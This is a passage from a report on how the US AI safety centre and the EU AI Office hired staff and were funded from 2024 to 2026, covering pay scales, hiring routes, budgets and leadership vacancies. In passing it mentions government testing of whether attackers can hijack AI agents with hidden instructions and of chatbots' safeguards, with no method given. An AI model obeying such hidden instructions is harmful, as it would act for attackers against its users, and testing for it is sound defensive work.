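Four of the seven came from NIST or elsewhere in the federal government. Only Christiano had worked at a leading AI company, according to the biographies in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* and the February announcement. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and later started the testing group that became METR.

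Officials described the rest of the staff but did not say how many there were. In June 2024, NIST (2024) told its advisory committee that the team came from AI companies, universities and government, and had offices in San Francisco and Washington. Kelly told Allen in July that she was recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford. Allen mentioned that the UK institute had dozens of technical staff, but Kelly gave no figure for the US institute, either then or in TIME's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), an interview published that September. In December, Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024) reported that NIST as a whole had 3,400 employees, plus about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdocs, but gave no separate figure for the institute.

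NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024) lists 28 posts for its AI work, the closest official figure to a headcount for the institute. It is a poor substitute because it counts posts rather than people and includes NIST's wider AI research.

Most of the staff were probably recent hires. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for" because the new administration planned to dismiss NIST workers still on probation, which usually lasts for the first year of a federal job. That prediction makes sense only if much of the institute's staff had joined since early 2024.

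### What Congress gave

Congress settled the institute's first budget about halfway through fiscal 2024. It let NIST spend up to $10 million on setting up the institute, but cut NIST's overall budget by nearly 12%, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. The money could cover salaries, offices and computing. Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had asked for another $10 million but did not get it.

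For fiscal 2025 the administration asked for much more, although published versions of the request differ. WTTL's *FY 25 Budget Requests Released* reported $50 million for the institute, while the Office of Management and Budget listed $65 million for AI work across the Commerce Department. NIST's own submission is the best guide because it itemises the spending. NIST asked to add $47.7 million and 44 posts to its existing $35 million and 28 posts for AI. The new money was for both the institute and NIST's wider AI research and testing, and the submission gave no separate total for each.

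NIST would have spent about $5.7 million of the increase, or 12%, on pay and benefits, and $27.5 million on research contracts and grants. The 44 posts included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists. NIST budgeted for only 33 full-time equivalents in the first year because it assumed that recruitment would take time.

In the submission, NIST forecast that with the extra money it would evaluate three benchmarks on new AI testbeds in 2025, rising to 12 in 2029, and that without it, it would evaluate none in any of those years. NIST had an incentive to understate what it could do without the money, but the forecast suggests that it saw little room for this work in its existing budget.

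The request was unlikely to succeed. NIST put the proposed increase for the whole agency at $38.5 million, less than the AI increase alone, so the plan relied on ending one-off projects that members of Congress had added to earlier budgets. Republicans on the House Appropriations Committee wanted to cut NIST's budget by 6% instead, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024).

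Congress did not pass a normal budget for fiscal 2025. A law of 15 March 2025 instead extended the previous year's funding arrangements to the end of September (Public Knowledge, 2025). The institute again received $10 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Kelly's team had therefore spent its last months under Biden without knowing its budget for the year.

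### The Technology Modernization Fund

In July 2024 the institute received another $10 million outside the normal budget process, from the Technology Modernization Fund. The money was for building evaluation tools, testing AI models and their safeguards, writing guidance and doing technical research, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Congress had created the fund in 2017 to help civilian agencies replace old technology, and had added $1 billion in 2021, according to MeriTalk. The spending could be justified from an IT fund because federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them.

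Sources disagree about whether the institute had to pay the money back. Stevens called it a one-time grant, while the think tank IFP, in a 2026 analysis of the centre's budget, calls it a loan spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. If the institute drew the money evenly over those two years, it had received less than $2 million by the time Biden left office.

The money suited contractors or fixed-term employees better than permanent staff, because a manager who used it to hire a permanent researcher would have to find the salary elsewhere once it ran out. Stevens made a similar point when she told FedScoop that AI safety needed "consistent and sufficient appropriations".

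The institute's $10 million could have paid for roughly 43 people for a year if it bought nothing else. This estimate uses the average salary of about $128,000 for the 44 posts in NIST's request, and IFP's estimate from NIST's accounts that an employee costs about 1.8 times her salary once benefits and overheads are included. If everyone earned the top General Schedule salary, the money would have paid for about 28 people. The institute also needed computing power and outside contractors, so its payroll was presumably smaller, although staff on loan may have added to the team.

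### Ways to hire

Federal agencies normally fill jobs through competitive hiring. The agency advertises the post, checks that applicants meet the formal requirements, ranks them and gives preference to military veterans before a manager chooses. This protects applicants from favouritism, but it can take months, and human resources staff without technical training may do the first screening.

Direct-hire authority allows an agency to skip the ranking and the veterans' preference when candidates are scarce or the need is critical. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, approved it for certain AI posts across government in December 2023, a few weeks after the institute's announcement. An agency using it still has to advertise the job, and the authority does not raise the salary.

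Fixed-term appointments suit work with an end date, such as a project funded by the Technology Modernization Fund, and people who want to work in government only briefly. They are less attractive to someone who would have to leave a secure job, particularly when the next administration may not want the work done.

The institute could also borrow staff from other agencies on secondments, which the federal government calls details. IFP suggests that the lending agencies keep paying these staff, as a stopgap for the centre's shortage of money. A small institute can get a biologist or security specialist almost free this way, but the lending agency can ask for them back.

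The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) allows similar loans of staff from universities, state and local governments, and some non-profits. An assignment lasts up to two years at first, and the two employers agree on who pays what. A professor can keep her university job and often her salary. Reich's public service leave from Stanford would fit an IPA assignment, though the Commerce Department did not say which arrangement it used.

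Companies cannot lend staff under the IPA. An OpenAI engineer who wanted to work for the institute would normally have had to resign, whereas the UK institute could in principle take her on secondment at company pay. The American rule avoids some conflicts of interest but excludes many of the people who know the newest models best.

### Pay limits

The main federal pay scale, the General Schedule, has 15 grades with ten steps in each. The top step of the highest grade, GS-15, paid $195,200 in the Washington area in 2025, according to IFP. NIST has its own, broader pay bands, which give managers more freedom to set salaries within a band. NIST's request for fiscal 2025 assumed the following salaries for the 44 new AI posts.

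| NIST pay band | Budgeted salary | New posts |
|---|---|---|
| ZA II (administrative) | $75,251 | 4 |
| ZP III (scientific and professional) | $99,097 | 13 |
| ZP IV | $139,251 | 15 |
| ZP V | $163,796 | 12 |

These figures are budget assumptions, so actual offers may have been higher or lower. The highest is still about $31,000 below the GS-15 maximum.

NIST can pay above that maximum in two main ways: by creating senior-level or senior scientific posts, which federal pay rules place above GS-15, or by appointing people through the excepted service, which covers jobs outside the ordinary competitive system. IFP thinks the centre needs these exceptions for senior researchers and team leaders. How often the institute used them before 2025 is not public.

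The US institute appears to have started smaller than the British one mainly because it could afford fewer salaries, not because of limits on pay. The UK institute's top advertised salary, worth about $195,000 in May 2026, almost exactly matched the GS-15 maximum, and both were far below what AI companies pay. When Allen remarked to Kelly that her recruits could be making "a gazillion dollars" in the private sector, she replied that it was inspiring to see so many patriots in the field.

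### A poor parent agency

NIST was short of money before it took on the institute. In February 2023 the National Academies' *Deficient Facilities Adversely Affect National Institute of Standards and Technology's Mission* (2023) described leaks and floods that had destroyed an electron microscope and driven researchers out of a basement quantum computing lab. Restoring the buildings just to their original condition would cost $834 million, according to Nextgov's *NIST Facilities ‘Well Overdue’ for Modernization, Report Says* (2023). A year later a Washington Post investigation, as summarised by the Daily Caller News Foundation, reported black mould, blackouts, unreliable internet and thin staffing.

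The damaged buildings may have harmed NIST's reputation more than they disrupted the institute's daily work. The damaged laboratories were in Maryland and Colorado, while the institute had offices in Washington and San Francisco, and testing a language model does not require a humidity-controlled lab. But a candidate choosing between NIST and an AI company would have seen the headlines about the damage.

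The budget cut was a more direct threat to recruitment. NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, told the House science committee on 22 May 2024 that the agency had frozen hiring and let students and postdocs go. AIP's *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges* (2024) reports that the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, worried that new duties such as AI were distracting NIST from its core work. The freeze cannot have stopped all recruitment at the institute, since Kelly described new recruits two months later. NIST staff who had just lost their postdocs had reason to resent a new unit that was hiring.

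Locascio and Kelly gave different accounts of the institute's finances. Locascio warned in May that the work would be "very, very tough" without additional funding. In September, when TIME asked about the mould and leaks, Kelly answered that the institute "absolutely" had the resources to meet its duties under the executive order. The Technology Modernization Fund award came between the two statements and may explain part of the change. Kelly was also still recruiting, so she was unlikely to say publicly that the institute was short of money. In the same interview, she recalled senators of both parties saying that the $10 million should have been $100 million.

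Kelly also relied on people the institute did not pay. She told TIME that a consortium of 280 companies, universities and civil society groups supported its work. The members contributed expertise and feedback on guidance, but they could not replace independent testers because they included AI companies whose models the institute intended to test.

### Objections to Paul Christiano

In March 2024, before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* reported anger among NIST employees. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future, would damage the institute's objectivity. Some had allegedly threatened to resign. There was also a complaint about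 procedure, because the choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

The story relied on two anonymous sources, so it is unclear whether the "revolt" involved a few people or a whole laboratory. Ars Technica treated the opposition as "rumors" in an April article quoted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*. That headline overstated Christiano's job, since Kelly ran the institute and Christiano led its safety work.

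Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists defended the choice of Christiano to VentureBeat, pointing out that Biden's order gave the institute work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. He considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. Raimondo went ahead with the appointment in April and called the five new leaders the best in their fields, without mentioning the objections.

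Kaushik's reply is convincing on competence, since few people had as much experience testing advanced models as the appointee, but it does not really answer the worry about objectivity. NIST's standing depends on companies and scientists trusting its measurements, and some employees may have objected to any appointee with strong public views on AI risk. The dispute probably made the institute's early recruitment more awkward, though there is no evidence that the institute lost any staff because of it.

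### The change of administration

Donald Trump's election in November 2024 gave potential recruits a stronger reason to hesitate. He had promised to repeal the executive order behind much of the institute's work, and Congress had not passed the bill that would have established the institute in law. Locascio was leaving NIST for a non-profit. Kelly had told TIME in September that she considered AI safety science bipartisan, and the Republican senator Mike Rounds's praise for NIST's work on AI was some evidence of this. Trade groups representing Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying to make the institute permanent.

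Trump rescinded the order when he took office in January 2025, but that did not abolish the institute. Its staff kept their jobs for the time being, though many were still on probation.

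## January 2024 to December 2025: the EU AI Office recruits under Commission staff rules

The European Commission announced the AI Office on 24 January 2024 and set it up four weeks later, but at first the office had no staff of its own. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2024) in March that two existing policy units would do its work until the EU had formally adopted the AI Act. Both units belonged to DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department, which the AI Office is still part of. By autumn 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, perhaps half of whom had come from the Commission's existing AI teams.

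### From 100 people to 140

The Commission first planned for about 100 people at the AI Office. It told national diplomats that it would attract 80 employees from elsewhere and transfer 20 of its own, according to meeting minutes cited in *Commission's staffing and financing of AI Office raises eyebrows in capitals* (Kroet, 2024). On 29 May 2024, the Commission announced a new total of more than 140. About 80 of them still had to be recruited, according to *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (Kroet, 2024).

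The number of new recruits had therefore stayed at 80. The total rose by 40 because the Commission now counted about 60 existing staff instead of 20. It had decided to turn a whole directorate of DG CONNECT into the AI Office, as Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024) reported, and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, became the office's head. In a job advert from that December, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2024), the European Commission promised that 80 new experts would "more than double" the staff working on AI, which is consistent with a starting staff of about 60.

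The EU AI Office's planned staff of 140 was easy to mistake for its actual headcount. Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024) reported that the office would have its 140 staff when it began work on 16 June 2024, although the Commission had yet to hire more than half of them. A Danish copy of the Commission's web page, the European Commission's *Det Europæiske Kontor for Kunstig Intelligens*, still gave the figure in the future tense in March 2025.

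Actual staff counts appeared in 2025. In May the AI Office had 100 full-time positions and planned to reach 140 by the end of the year, according to Kroet (2025), *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, an EU web page written about a year after the launch, described a team of more than 100 experts. That autumn *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, from the news site Transformer, reported that the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year.

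| Date | Number | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | about 100 | plan, including 20 transfers |
| May 2024 | more than 140 | plan, including about 60 existing staff |
| December 2024 | about 140 | plan for the end of 2025 |
| May 2025 | 100 | full-time positions |
| Mid-2025 | more than 100 | "experts" in the team |
| Autumn 2025 | more than 125 | staff |

The reorganisation supplied about 60 of the first 100 people. If all 60 stayed, the AI Office added about 40 people by May 2025 and at least 66 by the autumn. If any left, it must have hired more. But the office also gained a sixth unit, for health and life sciences, around mid-2025. If that unit's staff came from elsewhere in the Commission, some of the growth came from another transfer.

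It is unclear whether the AI Office reached 140 staff by the end of 2025. With all 35 planned recruits, it would have had at least 161. But Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, claimed only "more than 140" in a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament. In May 2026, the Commission's website still gave the older figure of more than 125. The office most likely hired fewer than 35 people by December 2025 or lost some existing staff.

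The AI Office's funding was limited from the start. The Commission told the diplomats that it had not planned for extra funding in the EU's 2021–2027 budget. It planned to take the money from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds projects in areas such as cybersecurity and supercomputing. Denmark, Finland and Sweden asked how it would redistribute the funds, and member states wanted reassurance that the office would have enough staff. Transformer cites an estimate by the Center for Future Generations, a think tank, that the AI Office had €46.5 million. The UK institute's predecessor started with £100 million, although some of that was for other work.

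### Enforcement staff and everyone else

Only two of the six units enforce the AI Act. The Regulation and Compliance unit (A2) drafts guidance and secondary legislation, supports the board of national regulators and takes part in investigations. The AI Safety unit develops tests for general-purpose models and looks for serious risks that the most capable ones may pose. The Commission's later recruitment call, *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), treats the two units together as the office's "enforcement team".

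Some of the AI Office's enforcement staff do not work on advanced models. In May 2025 the Regulation and Compliance unit advertised for a team leader to handle AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The unit also oversees technical standards, helps companies prepare for the law and manages the office's staff and budget.

Among the other units, Excellence in AI and Robotics funds research and innovation, while AI Innovation and Policy Coordination tracks the EU's AI policies and tries to help new companies. AI for Societal Good runs international projects, and the newest unit covers health and life sciences. The office also has posts for two advisers, one on science and one on international affairs.

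According to Virkkunen's 2026 figures, over 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked in the AI Safety unit. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) told applicants that they might join any of the office's then five units, so the Commission did not reserve that year's recruitment for enforcement jobs.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, considered the planned staffing far too low. In a late 2024 article in the European Business Review, he called for more than 200 people in the two enforcement units alone by the end of 2025, which was more than the Commission planned for all the units together. He pointed out that Virkkunen had promised 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The comparison is reasonable, but the two laws cover different companies and duties, so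 it does not show that AI enforcement needs the same number of people.

### Four routes into the office

The UK institute could add an allowance to civil service salaries and sometimes hire without open competition, while the Commission had to fit its AI specialists into four existing staff categories.

| Route | Who can use it | Length | Who pays the salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent official | EU officials and people who have passed an EU competition | no fixed end | Commission |
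| Temporary agent | other EU citizens, if no official or competition winner suits the job best | 1 to 3 years, then one extension of up to 2 | Commission |
| Contract agent | EU citizens who pass a selection test | 1 year at first, 6 at most | Commission |
| Seconded national expert | mainly employees of national, regional or local government | 1 year, with extensions of up to 4 | home employer |

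Permanent officials enter through competitions. Successful candidates do not get a job automatically, but departments can recruit them when a post becomes free. This route offers the most security and suits someone who wants a career in the EU institutions. It is a slow way to hire an expert in testing language models, unless that person has already passed a competition.

The European Commission's *Make a difference* (2025), the advert for the team leader on regulated products, shows how the Commission hires temporary agents. The Commission first offered the job to staff in its own departments and other EU institutions, and alerted people who had passed recruitment competitions. These candidates had priority over outsiders, and the Commission could hire a temporary agent only if none of them was the best fit.

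In the advert, the Commission asked for at least five years of legal experience, including four leading or coordinating a team. Yet a temporary agent would normally start at AD5, the entry grade for administrators, unless a current or planned competition in the field set another grade. The Commission could offer AD6 or AD7 depending on the candidate's experience and the labour market, and AD8 only "under very exceptional circumstances". Managers therefore had some room to raise offers to compete with other employers, but only within the ordinary pay scale.

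The AI Office's open recruitment calls in 2024 were for contract agents. The Commission needs money for their pay, but it can hire them without adding posts to the official list attached to the EU budget. That made contract agents useful to a new office that had too few permanent posts for its legal duties.

The drawback is limited job security. Under the 2026 call, a contract agent starts on a one-year contract, which can be extended to a maximum of six years in total. The AI Office used the same limits in 2024. A technology specialist who started in January 2025 would have to leave by January 2031 unless she found another kind of job in the institutions. The 2026 call covers function group IV, which includes technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff, and function group III, for paralegals.

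A Council of the European Union document describes contract staff, a category created in 2004, as performing support tasks. At the AI Office, contract staff do some of the central technical work, including designing model tests and investigating companies. A contract employee who has just learned to run an investigation may have to leave before it ends. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a policy organisation, argued in comments published by the Croatian news site tportal that the Commission needs to offer secure contracts as well as competitive pay.

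Seconded national experts cost the Commission less because their employers keep paying their salaries and social security. On 14 May 2024, Charalambous, a head of unit in the Commission's human resources department, wrote to member states asking for 20 such experts: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists (Charalambous 2024). The Commission would pay them allowances on top of their salaries.

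The European Commission's *Vacancy notice for a post of seconded national expert* (2024) sets out rules that exclude most people who build advanced AI. Applicants must have worked for their current employer for at least a year, and that employer must normally be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The notice lets the Commission make exceptions for other public bodies, universities and independent research institutes, but not for companies. Applications must also come through the country's permanent representation in Brussels. An engineer at the French company Mistral could not use this route, just as American companies could not lend engineers to the US institute.

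Secondments also risked taking AI specialists from governments that needed them. The AI Act required member states to appoint their own regulators the following year. A ministry with only two people who understood the technology might have been reluctant to lend one to Brussels and keep paying her salary. It is unclear how many of the 20 experts arrived, or whether the figure of "more than 125 staff" includes them. If all 20 came and the Commission counted them, they would make up about 16% of that total.

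### Take-home pay in Brussels

The Commission sets basic pay by function group, grade and experience, then adds allowances for people who have moved to work there and for those with families. Staff pay an EU tax on their salary instead of national income tax. Gross salaries in Brussels and London are therefore hard to compare directly.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* gives examples of net monthly pay for technology specialists in the first recruitment round of 2024. The site belongs to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. All three examples assume that the recruit moves to Belgium and lives with a partner.

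| Experience and family | Net pay per month | Net pay per year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, no children | €4,180 | €50,160 |
| More than five years, no children | €4,670 | €56,040 |
| More than five years, two children under six | €6,170 | €74,040 |

A machine learning engineer with six years' experience who moves from Warsaw to Brussels with her husband takes home €4,670 a month if she has no children. With two small children, she takes home €1,500 (32%) more. If she had only two years' experience and no children, she would take home €490 less. The children therefore add about three times as much to her pay as the four extra years of experience. A colleague who already lived in Brussels would probably take home less, because the expatriation allowance is meant for people who come from elsewhere.

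Her pay without children was close to the bottom of the British range. The UK institute's lowest technical salary in 2024 was £65,000, which leaves about £4,020 a month after income tax and National Insurance, or roughly €4,700 at the exchange rate of the time. Employee pension contributions would reduce this British take-home pay slightly, but someone with six years' experience could expect to start above the lowest salary. A parent's €6,170 a month in Brussels was more than the take-home pay at the bottom of the institute's next level, about €5,840.

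Lawyers and policy officers could earn about €4,100 to €8,600 a month, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Job Opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy Backgrounds* (2024). These are good salaries by Brussels standards, and lawyers who specialise in EU digital law are easier to find there than people who can test an advanced AI model.

### The 2024 recruitment rounds

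The AI Office opened its first two recruitment calls, for technology specialists and administrative assistants, on 7 March 2024, according to era.gv.at's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024). Candidates had less than three weeks to respond. Technology specialists needed a master's degree in a relevant subject and at least a year of technical work, so recent graduates could apply.

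Besides answering the call, candidates had to register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which runs recruitment tests for the EU institutions. Managers then searched the database of registered candidates for the best matches and could invite them to a general multiple-choice test, an interview or both. Under the 2026 call, which uses the same system, neither the test nor the interview commits the Commission to making an offer.

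The Commission expected to interview technology specialists between late spring and autumn 2024 and the first to start that autumn, about six months after the application deadline. On 12 December, more than eight months after the deadline, it described the March calls as still "undergoing recruitment". Some specialists may have started by then, but recruitment had not finished.

According to Transformer, the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists through rounds in March and July 2024. They made up about a third of the 80 planned recruits. The July round may have been the call for seconded experts, which closed on 25 July and included six technology posts. If so, up to six of the 27 were on loan from national employers.

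The legal and policy round opened in December 2024 and closed on 15 January 2025. Interviews were due early in 2025, and jobs were to start from spring, only a few months after the deadline. Applicants needed at least three years' experience in EU digital law or policy. The timetable may have been shorter because the Commission was partly recruiting people who already worked in or around the EU institutions.

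The AI Safety unit did attract some strong candidates. Its first staff member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and RAND. Simon Möller came from Google, and Friederike Grosse-Holz from the UK institute. Wout Schellaert, who had tested models for OpenAI as a contractor, joined in early 2025 but had left by August 2026, according to tportal. The Commission was competing for specialists with the UK institute as well as with AI companies. Transformer found from LinkedIn profiles that at least two AI Office employees moved to the institute in 2025.

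Slow recruitment left less time to prepare for the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office missed its 2 May deadline for the code of practice, a voluntary document that helps companies follow those rules. An official blamed requests for longer consultations, and about 1,000 people were helping to draft the code, so the delay is weak evidence of a staff shortage.

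### The AI Safety unit waits for a head

The AI Safety unit had no permanent head for its first year and a half. In June 2024 Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) relayed a report by the news service Contexte that Dragoș Tudorache would get the job, but he was never appointed. Tudorache had co-led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act and had argued strongly for an EU body to oversee AI.

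On 17 June 2024, Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) named the heads of the other four units, all ready to start with the reorganisation. An internal source did not expect a head of the AI Safety unit to be appointed before the summer. Sioli ran the unit herself until the end of 2025 while also heading the AI Office.

Bertuzzi (2025) first reported on 19 December 2025 that the Commission had permanently appointed Matthieu Delescluse as head of AI safety in its AI Office. tportal, citing Politico, dates the appointment to January 2026, so the Commission probably chose Delescluse in December and formally appointed him in January. He was a longstanding Commission official who had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety.

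Low pay cannot fully explain the delay. Delescluse already worked for the Commission, which had filled the other four posts with people it could appoint immediately. The Commission may have spent 2024 and 2025 looking for someone with more technical experience and then given up, or its senior managers may have disagreed about the candidates. Meanwhile, researchers had to decide whether to join a new unit without knowing who would run it.

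The post of lead scientific adviser was empty for even longer. The adviser was to guide the AI Office's scientific work, especially its testing of general-purpose models. The Commission received dozens of applications in November and December 2024, but Bertuzzi reported that the post was still vacant a year later. For all of 2025, the AI Office therefore lacked the two people who should have led its technical work.

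### Pay, delays and nationality

Transformer's article, the fullest public account of these hiring problems, attributes them to low pay, a slow hiring process and pressure to balance nationalities. It probably dates from autumn 2025, because the latest event it mentions took place in mid-September that year.

Transformer quotes the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who thought the AI Office's salaries would look good in almost any other sector but could not compete with what AI specialists earn. Recently advertised jobs paid between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, said the Commission's rigid pay scales left it little room to attract people from the private sector.

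Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates had taken other jobs while waiting for the Commission. He is not a neutral observer, because his employer lobbies for stronger AI rules and, as the article discloses, funds Transformer's publisher. But the Commission's own timetable supports his claim, since few researchers would turn down another good offer for a one-year contract that might start in nine months.

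The AI Office accepts applications only from EU citizens, which excludes most British and American researchers, including those already working in Europe. The UK institute accepts almost all nationalities for many of its technical jobs. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said Europe had few people with the right skills and that many preferred the United States or cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

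EU institutions can make exceptions to the citizenship rule in some circumstances, as the Commission pointed out in 2023 when it chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as its chief competition economist. She withdrew after criticism from French president Emmanuel Macron and others. The Commission later said it would prefer a European as lead scientific adviser. After the Scott Morton affair, its managers had good reason to avoid appointing another foreigner, even where the rules allowed it.

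The evidence on national quotas is weaker. Transformer reported pressure to balance staff from all 27 member states, but Baneth doubted that any formal rule required it and thought the pressure was political. In its May 2025 advert for a team leader, the Commission encouraged applications from 15 underrepresented countries, including Germany, Poland and the Netherlands, but said it would recruit strictly on merit and reserve no jobs for any nationality. Managers may still have considered nationality informally, but nobody in Transformer's article names a candidate who lost a job because of it.

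Transformer's article contains no reply from the Commission. The closest to a reply came months earlier, in May 2025, when a senior AI Office official told Kroet only that the search for a scientific adviser was continuing. In practice, the Commission responded by planning more jobs, and in November 2025 MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that it wanted 53 additional staff. The Commission's 2026 call still offered contract agents an initial one-year contract and required candidates to have EU citizenship and take the same EPSO test.

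## 2025 and 2026: the US centre loses directors and staff while its tasks grow

The US institute outlasted the administration that founded it, but by November 2026 it had changed its name twice and lost two directors within four months. It was still receiving $10 million a year, although the Trump administration and Congress had given it much more to do.

### Survival under two new names

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in February 2025, while the planned dismissals at NIST put its newer staff at risk. The institute survived, but it is unclear how many of its staff NIST dismissed and how many others left. It was recruiting by 19 December 2025, when NIST published *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a call for engineers, AI researchers, and cyber and biosecurity experts to work in San Francisco or Washington.

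The centre still has no reliable public headcount. In November 2026 the Associated Press called it "tiny" and mentioned departures without saying how many, in an article published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Even a payroll figure would leave out some of the people doing the work, because the centre also takes guest researchers and works with non-profits. The best available guide to its size is the number of staff its budget can pay for.

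Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025 and changed its priorities, making it industry's main contact in government for testing and joint research, SSTI reported. MacKenzie still saw the change as a continuation of the core mission. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wants to establish the centre in law, similarly told a House hearing in January 2026 that the old and new bodies had many of the same functions, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

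At that hearing Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wanted the centre to focus on standards, which he considered NIST's strength. By July he was telling lawmakers that the centre needed to recruit talented people to test models. The two jobs need different skills, and someone who can negotiate a technical standard with companies may not know how to break a chatbot's safeguards.

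The centre became CAISSI between 29 September and 12 October 2026. Trump signed his order on "super intelligence" on the first date, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and a Reuters report carried by CNA used the new name on the second. Congress may change the name again, because Obernolte's bill would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", restoring the initials CAISI.

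### Seventeen tasks and then some more

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the centre 17 tasks, by NIST's count. They include researching AI security, comparing American models with foreign ones and writing voluntary standards. The plan only recommends these tasks, as IFP points out, so the centre can leave some undone without breaking the law.

The projects in the December recruitment notice require many kinds of expertise. One project tests whether attackers can hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. Others measure how well models find software flaws or design biological molecules, look for foreign political bias, and study whether AI makes workers more productive. A team of 20 or 30 could have only one or two specialists in each area, and would lose much of its knowledge of biology or hacking if one of them resigned.

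Congress added more tasks in the fiscal 2026 budget deal, under which NIST was to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities and foreign models, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary reviews of new models put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of developing classified tests (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The centre has a role in the administration's testing framework, according to CNA, but the federal government can expand its testing without expanding the centre.

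The centre may get more work from the voluntary safety accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. The centre would be an obvious choice to do the monitoring.

Meanwhile the centre stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. A staff shortage may explain it, since preparing a report for publication takes time away from testing. Officials may instead have decided to keep the results private, and the public evidence does not show which explanation is correct.

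### Four figures for the budget

The figures given for the centre's annual budget range from $10 million to $100 million, but only the $10 million figure is money it has received.

| Figure | Amount per year | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | up to $10 million | Congress approved it in January 2026, and a stopgap law broadly extended the year's funding levels to 11 December |
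| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | Congress had passed no regular 2027 budget by mid-November |
| H.R. 9363 | $20 million for fiscal 2027 to 2032 | A House committee approved it in June, but it had not reached the floor by 17 September |
| Obernolte's estimate | close to $100 million | He withdrew an amendment for this sum in June and repeated the estimate in July |

The $10 million was part of $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (ARI, 2026), in which House members urged appropriators to fund that work fully in 2027. A share of the Technology Modernization Fund loan raised the centre's operating budget for fiscal 2026 to about $15 million. The loan ended with that year, so the centre probably began fiscal 2027 in October with a third less money.

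The president's request consists of an $11 million base and a $16 million expansion, according to IFP. The expansion would pay for rapid tests of advanced models, evaluations of Chinese systems and assessments of AI progress in different countries. But in the same budget, Trump asked Congress to cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House panel reins in Trump's proposed cuts to science funding*).

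Much of that cut would fall on earmarks, the local projects that members of Congress add to the budget. Excluding earmarks, NIST's funding would drop by about 28%, from $1.19 billion to $854 million. The House panel proposed a cut of about 14% on the same basis. Under either proposal, the centre would be trying to grow while NIST shrank, as happened in 2024.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises the Senate's version of the Commerce Department's budget, which provides $81.1 billion across all the agencies it covers. By 17 November the committee's chair, Susan Collins, had not announced whether or when members would debate its bills, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Agencies generally cannot start new programmes under a stopgap law, so the $16 million expansion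 had to wait.

### H.R. 9363

Obernolte's bill would give the centre its first legal basis, and the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a director within three months. It would also let him hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals outside the normal federal rules on recruitment and pay, with salaries up to the vice president's official rate, roughly $290,000.

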